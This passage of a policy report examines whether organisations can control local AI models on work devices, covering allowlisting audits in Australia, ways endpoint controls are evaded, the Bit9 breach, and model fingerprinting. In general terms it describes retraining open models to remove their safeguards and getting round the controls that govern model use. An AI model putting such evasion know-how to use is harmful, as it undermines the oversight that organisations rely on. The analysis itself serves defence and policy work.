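Turning the model off may weaken security. In *How to disable the browser from downloading model files*, vvanglro hulk (2025) asked why Chrome kept downloading the files after they had switched off the related experimental settings. Thomas Steiner replied that Chrome had begun using the model to detect scams, and he doubted that disabling scam detection was a good idea. A company policy that removes the model presumably removes this protection too, unless Chrome has another way to provide it.

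Operating systems come with models too. Apple Intelligence runs a small model on recent iPhones and Macs, and Microsoft supplies one with its Copilot+ laptops. An organisation that wants no local models therefore has to find the settings that turn them off in each browser and operating system it uses.

Built-in models are still the easiest to control, because the company that supplies the model also provides a setting to turn it off, and most users never asked for the model and won't try to restore it. An open-weight model from Hugging Face has no such setting, and turning off Chrome's model doesn't stop the user from downloading a more capable one.

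### What an alert is worth

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when few devices run unapproved models. Suppose an organisation manages 10,000 devices and 100 of them (1%) run an unapproved model. A detector that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other devices would raise 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. These rates are illustrative, and real ones would differ between organisations.

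The detector correctly reports 90 of the 100 devices and misses ten. It also reports 2% of the remaining 9,900, which is 198 false alarms. The security team therefore has 288 alerts to examine, and only 31% of them are true:

share of alerts that are true = true alerts ÷ all alerts = 90 ÷ 288 ≈ 31%

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions for 10,000 devices | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
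|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% run an unapproved model, 90% detection, 2% false alarms | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| False alarms fall to 0.2% | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 10% run an unapproved model | 900 | 180 | 83% |

Perfect detection barely helps, because it adds only ten true alerts and removes no false alarms. Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes most alerts true, which is why Splunk's advice to filter out approved users matters so much. The last row implies that alerts become more reliable as the organisation's policy becomes less effective.

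Splunk's published tests don't provide measured rates to replace the assumed ones. Splunk lists a validation test and a unit test as passing for each of its three rules. The unit test runs the rule on a sample of recorded events and checks that it returns a result. This shows that the search works as written, but not what share of local models it would find across a real company or how many other programs it would report by mistake. Microsoft's documentation for its preview features lists the agents they support but also gives no detection or false-alarm rates. To measure both rates, a tester would need a group of devices where they already knew what each user was running.

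Even the 90 true alerts are of little use for preventing misuse, because each shows only that a device has an unapproved model. If one in every hundred people who run such models intends harm, the whole organisation would have one such person. That person's device would be behind just one of the 288 alerts, if the detector found it at all.

The alert does not distinguish that person from the others, because the logs these rules search normally record that a program started or a file appeared, not what the user asked the model or what it answered. To learn more, the security team would have to question the employee or examine the laptop, and do the same for many people who had only ignored a software policy.

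## How well has application allowlisting worked?

Allowlisting is stricter than the detection rules and app inventories that companies use to find local models, because it blocks every program that nobody has approved. Organisations adopted it to stop malware, long before staff could run AI models on their laptops. The best-documented example is Australia, where the government made allowlisting compulsory for its own agencies in 2013 and many of them struggled to put it in place. Even a well-run allowlist doesn't control which models an approved program loads.

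### How an allowlist recognises a program

When someone tries to start a program, the allowlisting software compares the program's file with its rules and blocks the file if no rule allows it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence agency, also advises the government on cyber security. Its guidance *Implementing application control* (2011, last updated 2023) accepts rules based on a file's fingerprint, its publisher's signature or its folder.

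A fingerprint rule contains the cryptographic hash of an approved file. The rule works whatever the file's name or location, and an altered copy will not match. A legitimate update will not match either. Sedgewick and colleagues point out in their guide for NIST that someone has to add the new version's hash or the program may stop working. An organisation with 100 approved programs that each update once a month would have to add 1,200 new versions a year.

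Publisher rules need less upkeep because many developers sign their programs digitally, and one rule can allow everything a company has signed, including future updates. Such a rule may also allow old versions with known security flaws, or products the organisation never meant to approve. ASD therefore wants publisher rules to name the product as well. A rule that named only Microsoft would presumably allow any software for running AI models that Microsoft had signed.

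The simplest allowlisting rules allow programs to run based on the folder they are in. ASD's sample settings for AppLocker, an allowlisting tool in Windows, let everyone run programs from the Program Files and Windows folders, apart from some subfolders. A runtime that an employee unpacks in their Downloads folder will therefore not start. Folder rules are safe only if ordinary users cannot add files to the allowed folders. NSA's *Application Whitelisting Trifold*, a factsheet on a feature that Microsoft built into Windows XP, recommends folder rules because they barely slow the computer and let most updates through.

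ASD does not accept allowlisting rules based on file names or anything else that is easy to change. Splunk's rules for finding local models rely heavily on names, which is reasonable for a search whose results an analyst will read but too weak for deciding what to block.

Under ASD's guidance, application control does not include common measures such as web filters that stop people from downloading programs, or online checks of a program's reputation before it runs. Reputation checks would be a particularly poor way to keep out local models, because the popular runtimes are legitimate software and presumably have good reputations.

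### Default deny and audit mode

Allowlist rules only matter if the software blocks any program they don't cover, a setting known as default deny.

Some products can instead prompt the user to accept or reject each unknown program (Sedgewick et al.). This may help against malware, since a user who did not try to start a program has a reason to reject it. It does not stop someone who wants to run an unapproved model, because that person will accept the prompt.

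An organisation that starts in audit mode might find within a month that the list lacks a program the payroll team uses every Friday, and add it before blocking starts. The organisation then has to switch to enforcement, because audit mode does not block malware.

The logs remain useful after the switch. ASD recommends recording both allowed and blocked programs, ideally with the file's name, the time and the user. On a laptop with default deny, a blocked attempt to start an unapproved runtime would therefore still leave a record.

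### Estimates of what it prevents

Sedgewick and his co-authors judge that allowlisting can be significantly more effective than antivirus software against unidentified malware, and that a properly configured system can stop most malware from running. Figures for how many attacks it prevents are harder to find.

The best-known figure comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which listed 35 security measures in 2010. The top four were allowlisting, prompt security updates for applications, prompt security updates for operating systems, and tight limits on who has administrator rights. According to *Cyber Attacks*, a 2014 report by the Australian National Audit Office, ASD advised that an agency that fully implemented these four would prevent at least 85% of targeted intrusions.

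The 85% applies to the four measures together, so it doesn't show how much allowlisting contributed. Allowlisting could stop most of the intrusions by itself, or it could add little to what updates stop. In its response to the audit, ASD called the four most effective as a package and wrote that "No single strategy can prevent a targeted cyber intrusion".

Allowlisting works better alongside software updates and limits on administrator rights. Rules that allow every program in a folder fail if users have the administrator rights to add programs to it. An allowlist also lets approved programs run even if they have security flaws, so updates are needed to fix those flaws.

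One estimate isolates the effect of allowlisting. ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems (which run equipment such as pumps and power plants), estimated that allowlisting would have mitigated 38% of the control system incidents reported to it in 2014 and 2015. Chemical Facility Security News (2016), a specialist blog, reported the figure from an ICS-CERT document.

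ICS-CERT's figure is far below ASD's 85%, but the two are not comparable, because ASD's covers four measures against targeted intrusions into government systems, while ICS-CERT's covers allowlisting alone against incidents in industry. "Mitigated" may also include attacks that allowlisting would have limited but not stopped. If anything, control systems should suit allowlisting better than offices do. Sedgewick and his co-authors consider it most practical on centrally managed machines that always run the same programs, and a computer that controls a pump probably changes less than an office laptop.

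Neither estimate comes from a company that sells allowlisting products, which makes them more credible. But both are judgements about what would have happened if organisations had used the measures properly, not results from an experiment that compared organisations with and without the measures.

Both estimates also concern attacks on an organisation's systems. They don't cover what an employee might do with a model after installing a runtime on their own work laptop. So neither is an estimate of the share of AI misuse that allowlisting would prevent.

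### The first three Australian audits

The Australian government made the top four measures compulsory in April 2013 and gave its agencies until July 2014 to implement them fully. ANAO examined seven agencies, including the tax office, the statistics bureau and the foreign affairs department, as they stood in November 2013. None complied with all four, and ANAO did not expect any to meet the deadline.

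Three of the seven agencies had allowlisting across their desktop computers. Two had left it in audit mode, and switched it to blocking as soon as the auditors raised the problem. Four did not deny by default, so staff without administrator rights could have loaded their own software. ANAO did not say which agency had which weakness, so these groups may overlap. In most cases the agencies used only simple folder and certificate rules. They blamed competing priorities, limited resources and difficulty getting specialist skills.

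An agency that runs allowlisting in audit mode can truthfully report that it has installed it. The auditors found the problem because they looked at the settings. Counts of how many organisations "have" an endpoint control, whether for malware or for AI models, can be misleading for this reason.

The results were better in ANAO's next audit, published in May 2016, which covered four other agencies. The financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC and the agriculture department complied with all four measures, but the federal police and the industry department did not. All four agencies had allowlisting on their desktops, but only two had it on their servers. They had also not reviewed their rules periodically to remove unused programs.

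ANAO later re-examined three of the original seven agencies. All three had promised a parliamentary committee that they would comply during 2016, but only the Department of Human Services did. The tax office had let its contractors choose their own allowlisting tools without an overall plan, and some areas had no allowlisting.

The immigration department had allowlisting rules on its desktops, but its settings let more than 1,400 users bypass them and run unapproved programs. The department chose these settings to give staff more flexibility. Its cyber security branch knew about the risk but put no other measures in place to reduce it.

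The follow-up also shows that agencies' own reports can overstate their compliance. The tax office and the immigration department each reported complying with three of the four measures, but ANAO found that the tax office complied with two and the immigration department with one.

Across the three audits, 3 of 11 agencies complied with all four measures. One of them, Human Services, did so while keeping its services available, even though it handled 172 billion Australian dollars in payments a year and had many old systems to maintain. ANAO concluded that nothing prevented agencies from implementing the measures, and that the three that complied had made security a priority. Allowlisting is therefore feasible in a large and complicated organisation, but most of the audited agencies did not fully comply with the four measures even with a legal duty, a deadline and auditors.

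### From four measures to eight

ASD later expanded the top four into the Essential Eight, where allowlisting is called "application control". ASD grades each measure from Maturity Level 0 to Level 3. Since July 2022, government departments and similar bodies have had to reach at least Level 2 on all eight.

ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports the results of a survey that 180 government bodies answered, 94% of the total. The table shows the percentage that reached Level 2 or higher.

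| Measure | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restrict macros (small programs inside Office documents) | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| Update operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Update applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Turn off risky features in applications | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restrict administrator rights | 40% | 31% | 46% |
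| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| All eight measures | 25% | 15% | 22% |

Twelve years after the mandate, 48% of the government bodies in the survey met the standard for application control. ASD's summary gives the figure for all eight measures, 22%, which is a poor measure of allowlisting. A body's overall level is that of its weakest measure, so the total could not have been higher than the 34% that reached Level 2 for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

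ASD raised the standard in November 2023 because attackers were increasingly misusing programs already on the machine. Level 2 now requires a yearly review of the rules and a Microsoft blocklist that ASD had previously required only at Level 3. A body that changed nothing could therefore have dropped a level, so the fall from 57% to 36% does not mean that a fifth of these bodies gave up allowlisting. The 57% and 48% figures measure different things, and only the figures for the last two years are comparable.

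Bodies that succeed on one of the eight measures seem more likely to succeed on the others. Based on the separate percentages, fewer than 1% of bodies would have reached Level 2 on all eight if the results had been unrelated, but 22% did. This fits ANAO's earlier view that an agency's priorities matter a great deal, although generous self-assessment could produce the same pattern.

The survey answers are self-reported, and two of the three agencies in ANAO's follow-up had overstated their compliance, so the true figures may be lower. ASD's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience* adds that the 22% takes account of compensating controls, which are alternative measures that ASD accepts if they give equivalent protection, so some of the government bodies that reached Level 2 may not have implemented every control that ASD recommends.

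In the 2025 survey, 59% of bodies reported that old technology had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, down from 71% a year earlier. The most common reasons for keeping it were a lack of dedicated funding and the lack of a workable replacement.

Later audits have continued to find large gaps. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports that, in a 2026 audit, the department that runs the Australian parliament's computer network was below the required level on seven of the eight measures. High turnover among its technical staff had made the risks harder to manage.

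These statistics may not continue in their present form for long. ASD announced in June 2026 that it would retire the Essential Eight within two years, according to Cyber Daily's *ASD says it will retire the Essential Eight within next 2 years* (2026). ASD launched the replacement, called the Essentials, in October. It is keeping both frameworks during the transition, and organisations still have to meet their current obligations. The new framework has no ladder of maturity levels, and organisations will report on each area of security separately, according to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*.

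### Whether it works and whether anyone has turned it on

The Australian record is mainly evidence about deployment. The auditors checked whether agencies had allowlisting and had set it up properly. They did not count the attacks it stopped or compare break-ins at agencies with and without it, so the 48% does not measure how often allowlisting works.

An agency can also miss the standard and still have some protection. One that has not reviewed its rules for two years misses Level 2, but its laptops may still block every unapproved program. By contrast, the immigration department's allowlist seemed adequate on paper but had no effect for more than 1,400 of its users.

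ASD's 85% estimate of effectiveness applies only to agencies that have fully implemented all four measures. A policymaker also needs to know how many organisations will use a measure properly. Suppose allowlisting blocked 90% of unapproved programs on laptops that had it, but only half of all laptops did. If unapproved programs were spread evenly across laptops, it would block 45% overall. A perfect allowlist on the same laptops would raise this to 50%, while extending the imperfect one to every laptop would raise it to 90%.

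Unapproved programs would probably be concentrated on the machines with the weakest rules, because staff who ask for exemptions often do so to run other software. This matters more for AI models than for malware, because people usually install model runtimes deliberately, while malware can arrive on anyone's laptop.

Australia's government agencies are also a favourable case for allowlisting. They have central management and technical staff, and the government that made the rule has direct authority over them. A private company that is not required to use allowlisting has less reason to persist when staff complain about it.

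### What it can do about runtimes

Default deny should work well against model runtimes in organisations that do enforce it. If a payroll clerk's laptop allows only a fixed set of office programs and the clerk downloads Ollama, the installer will not start, because ASD's definition of application control covers installers as well as the programs they install. Command-line runtimes such as llama.cpp will also be blocked, as will any runtime released after the list of allowed programs was set.

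An allowlist is better than Microsoft's policy for restricted software, which misses standalone programs and acts only after an unwanted app is on the device. Administrators who use an allowlist also don't have to keep up with new AI software.

The clerk could still download a file of weights and keep it on the laptop, but couldn't use it there unless an approved program could load it.

### Weights are data

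Allowlisting is harder to apply to model weights once the organisation has approved a program that can load them. ASD's list of what application control should cover includes ordinary programs, software libraries, scripts, installers and drivers, all of which contain instructions for the computer to carry out. A weights file normally contains numbers, and the program that loads it supplies the instructions for calculating with them.

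The allowlist checks the runtime only when it starts. After that, a general-purpose runtime can open a file of weights much as Word opens a document, so approving the runtime does not determine which models people use.

This weakens Kandakatla's proposed remedy, a catalogue of approved local models. An allowlist can restrict staff to the approved runtime, but it cannot by itself stop them from loading models outside the catalogue. The company could instead approve only an app that comes with one model and cannot load others. It would then depend on the app's developer to keep that restriction, and staff would lose much of the choice that makes open-weight models attractive.

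Programmers are harder to cover, because many need Python for their work and can also use it to run models. ASD's definition includes scripts and libraries, so a thorough allowlist could block a script that loads a model. But a programmer may write or change dozens of scripts in a day, and few organisations would want to approve each one. Sedgewick and his co-authors note that some products can only allow or block a whole class of scripts. With such a product, an organisation has to choose between banning Python and letting programmers run any Python script they write. It will probably let them run the scripts, even though programmers are the staff most able to run a model on their own.

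Chrome's built-in model gets through the same gap, even if the user doesn't intend it to. Chrome itself runs the model, so if an organisation has approved Chrome, its allowlist won't block the model.

In principle, an organisation could extend the allowlist to model weights. It would store the hash of each approved model, and the runtime or operating system would block any other model from loading. The rule would be strict because even a compressed version of an approved model has a different hash and would need its own entry.

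Default deny is practical for programs because most people rarely need a new one. They create and receive new data files all day, though, and a laptop that refused to open any file without prior approval would be useless for office work. A default-deny rule for weights would have to leave other data alone, so the software enforcing it would first need a reliable way to tell which files are weights.

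## How are endpoint controls evaded?

Security agencies mostly warn about attackers who evade endpoint controls by using a program that the rules already allow, an account that can change the rules, or a machine that the rules don't cover. None of these methods requires a flaw in the control itself. The agencies' guidance is mainly about intruders from outside the organisation, but an employee who wants to run a model can usually evade the controls more easily.

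### Software the organisation already trusts

An allowlist blocks unapproved programs, so an intruder can evade it by using approved ones. Windows comes with many Microsoft programs for maintenance and administration, and most allowlists approve them by default. Security agencies call the misuse of such programs "living off the land", which NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) defines as using tools already on the system instead of introducing malicious code.

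In living-off-the-land attacks, intruders use programs that the allowlist already permits, so they can succeed even when it works as configured. Monitoring software may not help much either, because the organisation's own staff use the same programs every day. Industrial Cyber's *Transnational cybersecurity agencies publish joint guidance on identifying, mitigating living-off-the-land techniques* reports that even organisations with mature security find it hard to distinguish malicious use from legitimate use, and that attackers need to spend little or nothing on tools of their own. The joint guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2024) also published, warns that Chinese and Russian state-sponsored groups have used this approach to get into critical infrastructure and stay there.

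Approved programs that can load weights, such as Chrome, are a milder version of the same problem.

### Why Australia changed its requirements in 2023

In November 2023, the Australian Signals Directorate added Microsoft's blocklist and a yearly rule review to Maturity Level 2. Its reasons included living off the land and what it had learned from assessing how organisations implemented the controls (Australian Signals Directorate, 2023).

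The required blocklist removes default approval from Microsoft's own programs that attackers are known to misuse. The required review catches rules that made sense when they were written but no longer do.

The blocklist is an odd addition to an allowlist, because the main attraction of an allowlist is that nobody has to keep track of which programs are dangerous. But once an allowlist approves a large set of programs by default, someone has to keep track of the dangerous ones within that set. The blocklist can cover only misuse that Microsoft knows about.

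ASD's new framework, the Essentials, moves further from fixed requirements. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that the framework describes outcomes and gives organisations more freedom in how to reach them, and that many of its recommended actions are matched to known attack techniques. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, welcomed the question of whether an organisation's security works, but said "someone has to answer it".

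### Administrator rights and weak rules

Administrators can bypass critical security settings, as the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) notes in its 2025 report to parliament, so a control on a laptop depends on limiting who can administer it. To reduce this risk, ASD tells organisations to check each request for administrator rights and to give administrators a separate account for that work. The share of government bodies that trained their administrators at least once a year fell from 51% in 2024 to 45% in 2025.

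According to ASD's application control guidance, the newer of Microsoft's two allowlisting tools can protect itself from an attacker who already has administrator rights, if the computer has suitable hardware.

Endpoint controls can also fail less noticeably when their rules are weak. Some rules rely on file names, an approach the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) rejects, and others weaken as exceptions build up. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) calls for exceptions to be few, documented and regularly reviewed. Under the model, organisations with appropriate exceptions can still meet a maturity level. This is sensible because some staff need unusual software, but it means an organisation can meet the standard while some of its users are exempt from part of it.

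### The Bit9 breach

Publisher rules depend on publishers keeping their signing credentials secret. In 2013 Bit9, a leading American seller of allowlisting software, admitted that it had failed to protect its own. The company had about 1,000 customers, including US government agencies and large defence, energy and financial companies, according to Firstpost's *Hackers Breached Security Firm Bit9, Then Attacked Its Customers*.

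Bit9's allowlisting product approved anything signed by Bit9 by default. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reported that intruders had stolen a signing certificate from the company and used it to sign malware, which at least three customers then received. A customer's allowlist would have let that malware run. Bit9 said the intruders got in through a handful of its own computers where it had failed to install the product, and that it had found no fault in the product itself.

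KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013) dates the start of the breach to July 2012. Bit9 learned of it on January 29, 2013, from an outsider who was not a customer. The company gave antivirus companies the fingerprints of 33 files that the attackers had signed. A spokesman would not say whether the attackers had harmed any customers.

Harry Sverdlove, Bit9's chief technology officer, said the attackers targeted Bit9 because they could not reach its customers directly. This is the company's own account, and it makes its product look good. But Jeremiah Grossman of WhiteHat Security, an outside expert, also thought that an attacker facing a well-defended Bit9 customer might have little choice but to go through Bit9 first. If they were right, allowlisting made the attack considerably harder, since the attackers had to break into a second company,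 but it did not deter them.

### A device outside the organisation's control

Bit9 mistakenly left a few machines on its own network without endpoint controls. Someone who wants to run a local model is more likely to use a laptop at home that doesn't have them.

A hacker who wants a company's customer records or control of a power plant has to get past the controls protecting them, but a person who wants a model to write a fraudulent email can use a private computer instead. Guidance on defending company networks therefore, if anything, overstates how much skill a person needs to evade controls on models.

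### Three kinds of user

How much evasion matters depends on who is using the laptop. Controls should work well when an employee who doesn't know the company's rule downloads a local AI app out of curiosity. If the laptop has a properly enforced allowlist, the installer won't start, and the employee has no reason to look for a way round it. This expectation is based on how the software works, not on measurements of what staff do. ASD found that 87% of government bodies gave their staff yearly security training in 2025, but it did not measure whether staff behaved differently afterwards.

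An employee who knows the rule and wants to get round it already has a valid account, the laptop and some idea of who gets exemptions, all of which an outside attacker would have to work for. ASD's maturity levels don't cover this case because they describe outside attackers. More than 1,400 users could bypass the Australian immigration department's allowlist, which shows how widely an organisation may grant that ability, but not how many of those users abused it. There is little basis for estimating what share of determined employees a control would stop on the work laptop. Many would probably use a private computer, because that is easier than defeating the control.

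The evidence is much better for skilled attackers. ASD based its three upper maturity levels on how much effort an attacker makes:

| Maturity level | Attackers it is meant to counter |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | Use widely available methods and look for any victim with a common weakness |
| Level 2 | Invest more time in a target and in better tools, and choose victims more selectively |
| Level 3 | Rely less on public tools and adapt to a particular target's controls, sometimes by tricking staff into helping |

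ASD advises organisations to plan for a level of effort rather than a particular group, because the same group may use basic methods against one target and advanced ones against another. It also says that Level 3 will not stop attackers who are "willing and able to invest enough time, money and effort", as Bit9's intruders appear to have been.

### What deterrence is worth

Supporters of endpoint controls can accept all of this and still want them, because a control that determined people can evade may still deter casual users, slow others down and leave a record of what they tried. ASD, for example, recommends the Essential Eight while saying only that it can help against the majority of cyberthreats, and few people would give up antivirus software because some malware gets through.

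Deterrence is the most convincing part of this reply, because some misuse probably depends on opportunity. A student who could make an abusive image of a classmate in five minutes on a school laptop might not bother if it meant finding another computer. Nobody has measured how many people would give up.

Delay helps most when defenders are rushing to fix something. For example, after an open-weight model turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, even a few days' delay would have given more users time to update. But an endpoint control imposes that delay only on people who depend on a controlled device. Anyone with a suitable computer of their own can start roughly as soon as the model downloads.

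Since November 2023, ASD has required organisations at Level 2 to store their allowlisting logs centrally and protect them from tampering. But the same update said that analysis at this level should focus on internet-facing systems rather than every device. An agency can therefore meet the standard without anyone checking which programs were blocked on staff laptops. The logs would still help investigators after an incident, though this is less useful against a catastrophe than against fraud.

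The reply is much weaker when the feared harm needs only one determined person. Suppose that 20 people try to misuse a model and a control stops each of them with a probability of 90%. If each would have committed a minor fraud, the control prevents about 18 of the 20 frauds, which is a very good result. If any one of them could cause a disaster, what matters is the chance that at least one gets through:

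chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (chance of stopping each person)^(number of people)

With 20 people this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The table gives the result for other illustrative numbers.

| People who try | Control stops each with 90% probability | Control stops each with 99% probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

The formula treats a success as certain to cause the harm, which is too pessimistic, because most serious attacks also need skills, money or materials that a model can't supply. It also treats each person's chances as independent, but one person who finds a way round a control may tell the others, and then most of them succeed.

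However, the 90% is the least realistic number. It might be reasonable for a mixed group of employees on managed laptops, most of whom would give up when the app didn't open. The people who could cause a disaster are likely to be more determined, and most can probably get a computer that no employer manages, so the chance of stopping them may be close to zero. An endpoint control could therefore prevent a lot of petty misuse but barely change the risk of a disaster.

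## Can a device tell a dangerous model from a harmless one?

A control that blocks every local model also blocks people who use one for ordinary work. Blocking only the dangerous models would bother far fewer people, but the device would need to recognise those models. Several methods can identify the model in a file, or the known model it was derived from. None of them can determine what the user wants the model for, which for most models matters more than which model it is.

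### Blocking every model or only some

Blocking every model is simpler, because the device only has to detect that a model is present. Searches for file types and program names, like Splunk's, can partly do this. But the rule also stops a lot of harmless use. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at over three million a month. Many of those are probably automated or repeat downloads, but only a tiny share are likely to be for crime.

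An organisation that wants to be more selective can use a blocklist or an allowlist of models. Each rule gets different cases wrong.

| Rule | Harmless use it blocks | Misuse it misses on the same device |
|---|---|---|
| Block every local model | All of it, including Chrome's scam detection | Misuse of hosted models |
| Block listed models | Lawful work with a listed model, such as security testing | Misuse of any model not on the list |
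| Allow only approved models | Any use of a model that nobody has reviewed yet | Misuse of an approved model |

The third rule suits a company, which can ask staff to wait while someone reviews a new model. The second is less restrictive and would make more sense for devices whose owners expect to choose their own software. Both depend on recognising models reliably and on someone having judged each one correctly beforehand.

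### Exact fingerprints

The most certain way to recognise a model is to look up its file's cryptographic hash in a list. Two different files almost never share a hash by accident, so a match means the device almost certainly holds the listed file. But any change to the weights changes the hash, so the list would need a separate entry for every variant.

People routinely make variants of a model for good reasons, such as compressing it to fit a laptop, converting it for another runtime, or training it further on legal documents or a language it handles badly. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, reports that Hugging Face hosts over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen model family. If each derivative came in five compressed versions, a complete list would need over half a million hashes for Qwen alone.

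A computer can quickly search a list of millions of files. The UK government's factsheet on child abuse material in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a border check that compares the files on a traveller's phone or laptop with a police database of known abuse images. The scan takes about 15 seconds, even though the database holds millions of files. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with the owners' consent and found intelligence they could act on in 70% of them. A list of exact files can therefore be very useful when offenders keep copies of the same material.

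However, the scan finds only images that the police already have, and the government acknowledges that it would miss newly made ones. A list of models would have the same weakness. It would recognise an unchanged copy of a popular file, but not a version that someone had compressed. Compiling the list would also take much more work for dangerous models, because an assessor would have to run and test each one, whereas an officer can usually tell what an image shows by looking at it.

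### What a publisher's signature proves

A model's developer could sign its weights the way software companies sign programs. One rule would then cover all the developer's official versions, including compressed ones.

Checking signatures would help an organisation that allows only approved models. It would do little for one that blocks only dangerous models, because a missing signature does not show that a model is dangerous. For example, a volunteer who compresses a Qwen model for other people's laptops cannot sign it as Alibaba. The device would have to reject that version or trust the volunteer's own signature. In the second case, somebody would have to decide which of many thousands of volunteers to trust.

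A valid signature also proves only where the weights came from. A well-known developer can validly sign a model that is very good at hacking.

Developers appear to have done little to help others trace their models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, and for several popular image and video generators. They found no mention of any technique for establishing a model's origin in any of the reports. The developers may have used such techniques without disclosing them, but a device maker can't build a check for a mark it doesn't know about.

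One such technique is a watermark, an identifying pattern that the developer builds into the model. Unlike a signature on the file, a watermark could in principle remain when other people adapt the model. But Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after common changes to a model, so a device could not rely on finding one in a legitimate variant.

### Tracing a model to its parent

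Researchers have been working on a more flexible approach, which is to establish whether one model descends from another. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether a suspect model is a modified version of a given base model or was trained independently from scratch. Modification includes further training and compression, so all the variants that defeat a list of hashes would count as descendants.

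The methods differ in what they compare, and the one in the 2025 paper compares behaviour. The tester derives a fingerprint from the base model and checks whether the suspect model responds in the same characteristic way. This works even if the suspect model is on somebody else's server and the tester can only send it text.

Other methods look inside the model while it runs. *FNF* (2026) gives two models the same inputs and measures how consistent their internal activity is. It is designed to recognise a model descended from another even when their internal structures differ.

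In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare language models by their attention, the part of a model that determines how much each word in a text affects the processing of the others. They write pairs of prompts that differ only by a small edit that creates a conflict in meaning, and record how each model's attention shifts between the two. They then score how closely two models' shifts match, with 1 being a perfect match. With 60 of these probes, related models scored above 0.98 and models from unrelated families scored below 0.22.

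That gap is so wide that a tester could put the dividing line almost anywhere inside it. The main tests used Llama and Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen2.5 models and others ranged from 3 to 14 billion weights, sizes that people run on their own machines. But these tests only show how well the method separates a chosen set of models, and a company's laptops could hold any model.

A fourth approach needs only the stored file. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026) computes statistics from certain tables of weights that most modern language models contain, without running the model. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also looks for a model's lineage in its weights. Methods that read the file seem best suited to an endpoint, because security software could check a model before any runtime opened it. A method that needs to run the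 model would take up several gigabytes of the laptop's memory each time.

The researchers intended the methods for developers who suspect that someone has copied their model, and for auditors who examine one suspect model at a time. Nobody seems to have published a test of these methods on ordinary endpoints, where the software would have to check every model it found, on modest hardware, with no expert to review doubtful results.

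Errors also add up when a device compares each model with a long list. Suppose a method wrongly matches unrelated models once in every 1,000 comparisons, and the list has 100 entries. The chance that a harmless model matches at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The error rate is illustrative, and the formula treats the 100 comparisons as independent. If some entries on the list resemble each other, the true chance of a false match would be lower. Still, a method that is 99.9% accurate in a dispute over one model could wrongly block almost a tenth of the harmless models on a company's laptops.

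Some models have several parents, because developers often merge two or more models by averaging their weights. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues wrote that research on descent had not yet addressed merged models. Zhang and colleagues' method, released a month later, is meant to handle them. Even with such a method, someone would have to decide how to treat a model merged from an approved model and a banned one.

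### Why descent is a poor guide to danger

Descent methods are useful because they ignore small changes, but a small change can be the difference between a harmless model and a dangerous one. Casper and colleagues say, without giving an exact count, that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that some variants exist specifically for malicious tasks. Each of these models is closely related to an ordinary one.

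If somebody retrained a Qwen model to stop refusing requests, a descent method would correctly identify it as derived from Qwen, but it would do the same for a version that a hospital had retrained to summarise patients' notes. If related models all score above 0.98, the score is unlikely to show which of the two is dangerous. An organisation could block the whole family and lose more than 100,000 derivatives, most of them presumably harmless, or it could allow the family and let through the model that no longer refuses requests.

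An exact fingerprint can single out the retrained version, but only after someone has found that file and put it on the list.

Even a perfect test for missing safeguards would only roughly indicate whether a model is dangerous. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's testers, so a model that still has them may be almost as useful to an attacker as one without them. And some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, such as a security tester who would otherwise have to keep explaining that the network belongs to a client.

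### The same model in different hands

Hacking is the hardest case for any list of dangerous models, because finding a flaw in a program is the same work whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. A company might use GLM 5.3, the model that turned Firefox's security fixes into attacks, to decide which of its own computers to update first. Its laptops would hold the same weights as an attacker's, so checking the hash, signature or descent could not tell them apart.

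Recognising the model gives the device some information about what the user could do with it. A model with no knowledge of dangerous viruses is less worrying, whoever uses it. Developers can try to produce such models by leaving the relevant material out of the training data, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. But one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, so the results seem to depend on how the developer does it.

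A device could in theory allow models whose developers had removed dangerous knowledge and block the rest. This might work for a specialised branch of biology that few users need. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method can work for hacking, because the skills of attackers and defenders overlap so much. A model that couldn't help an attacker might also be little use to people who repair software.

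A control would have to examine what the user types and what the model answers to learn what the user intends, as a hosted provider's classifiers do. Developers can release such filters along with their weights, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone who has the model can easily turn them off. An employer could perhaps keep a filter running on a managed laptop, where it would judge individual requests regardless of which model received them. Even so, a request to find the flaws in a piece of code often looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender.

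### Models made for one illegal use

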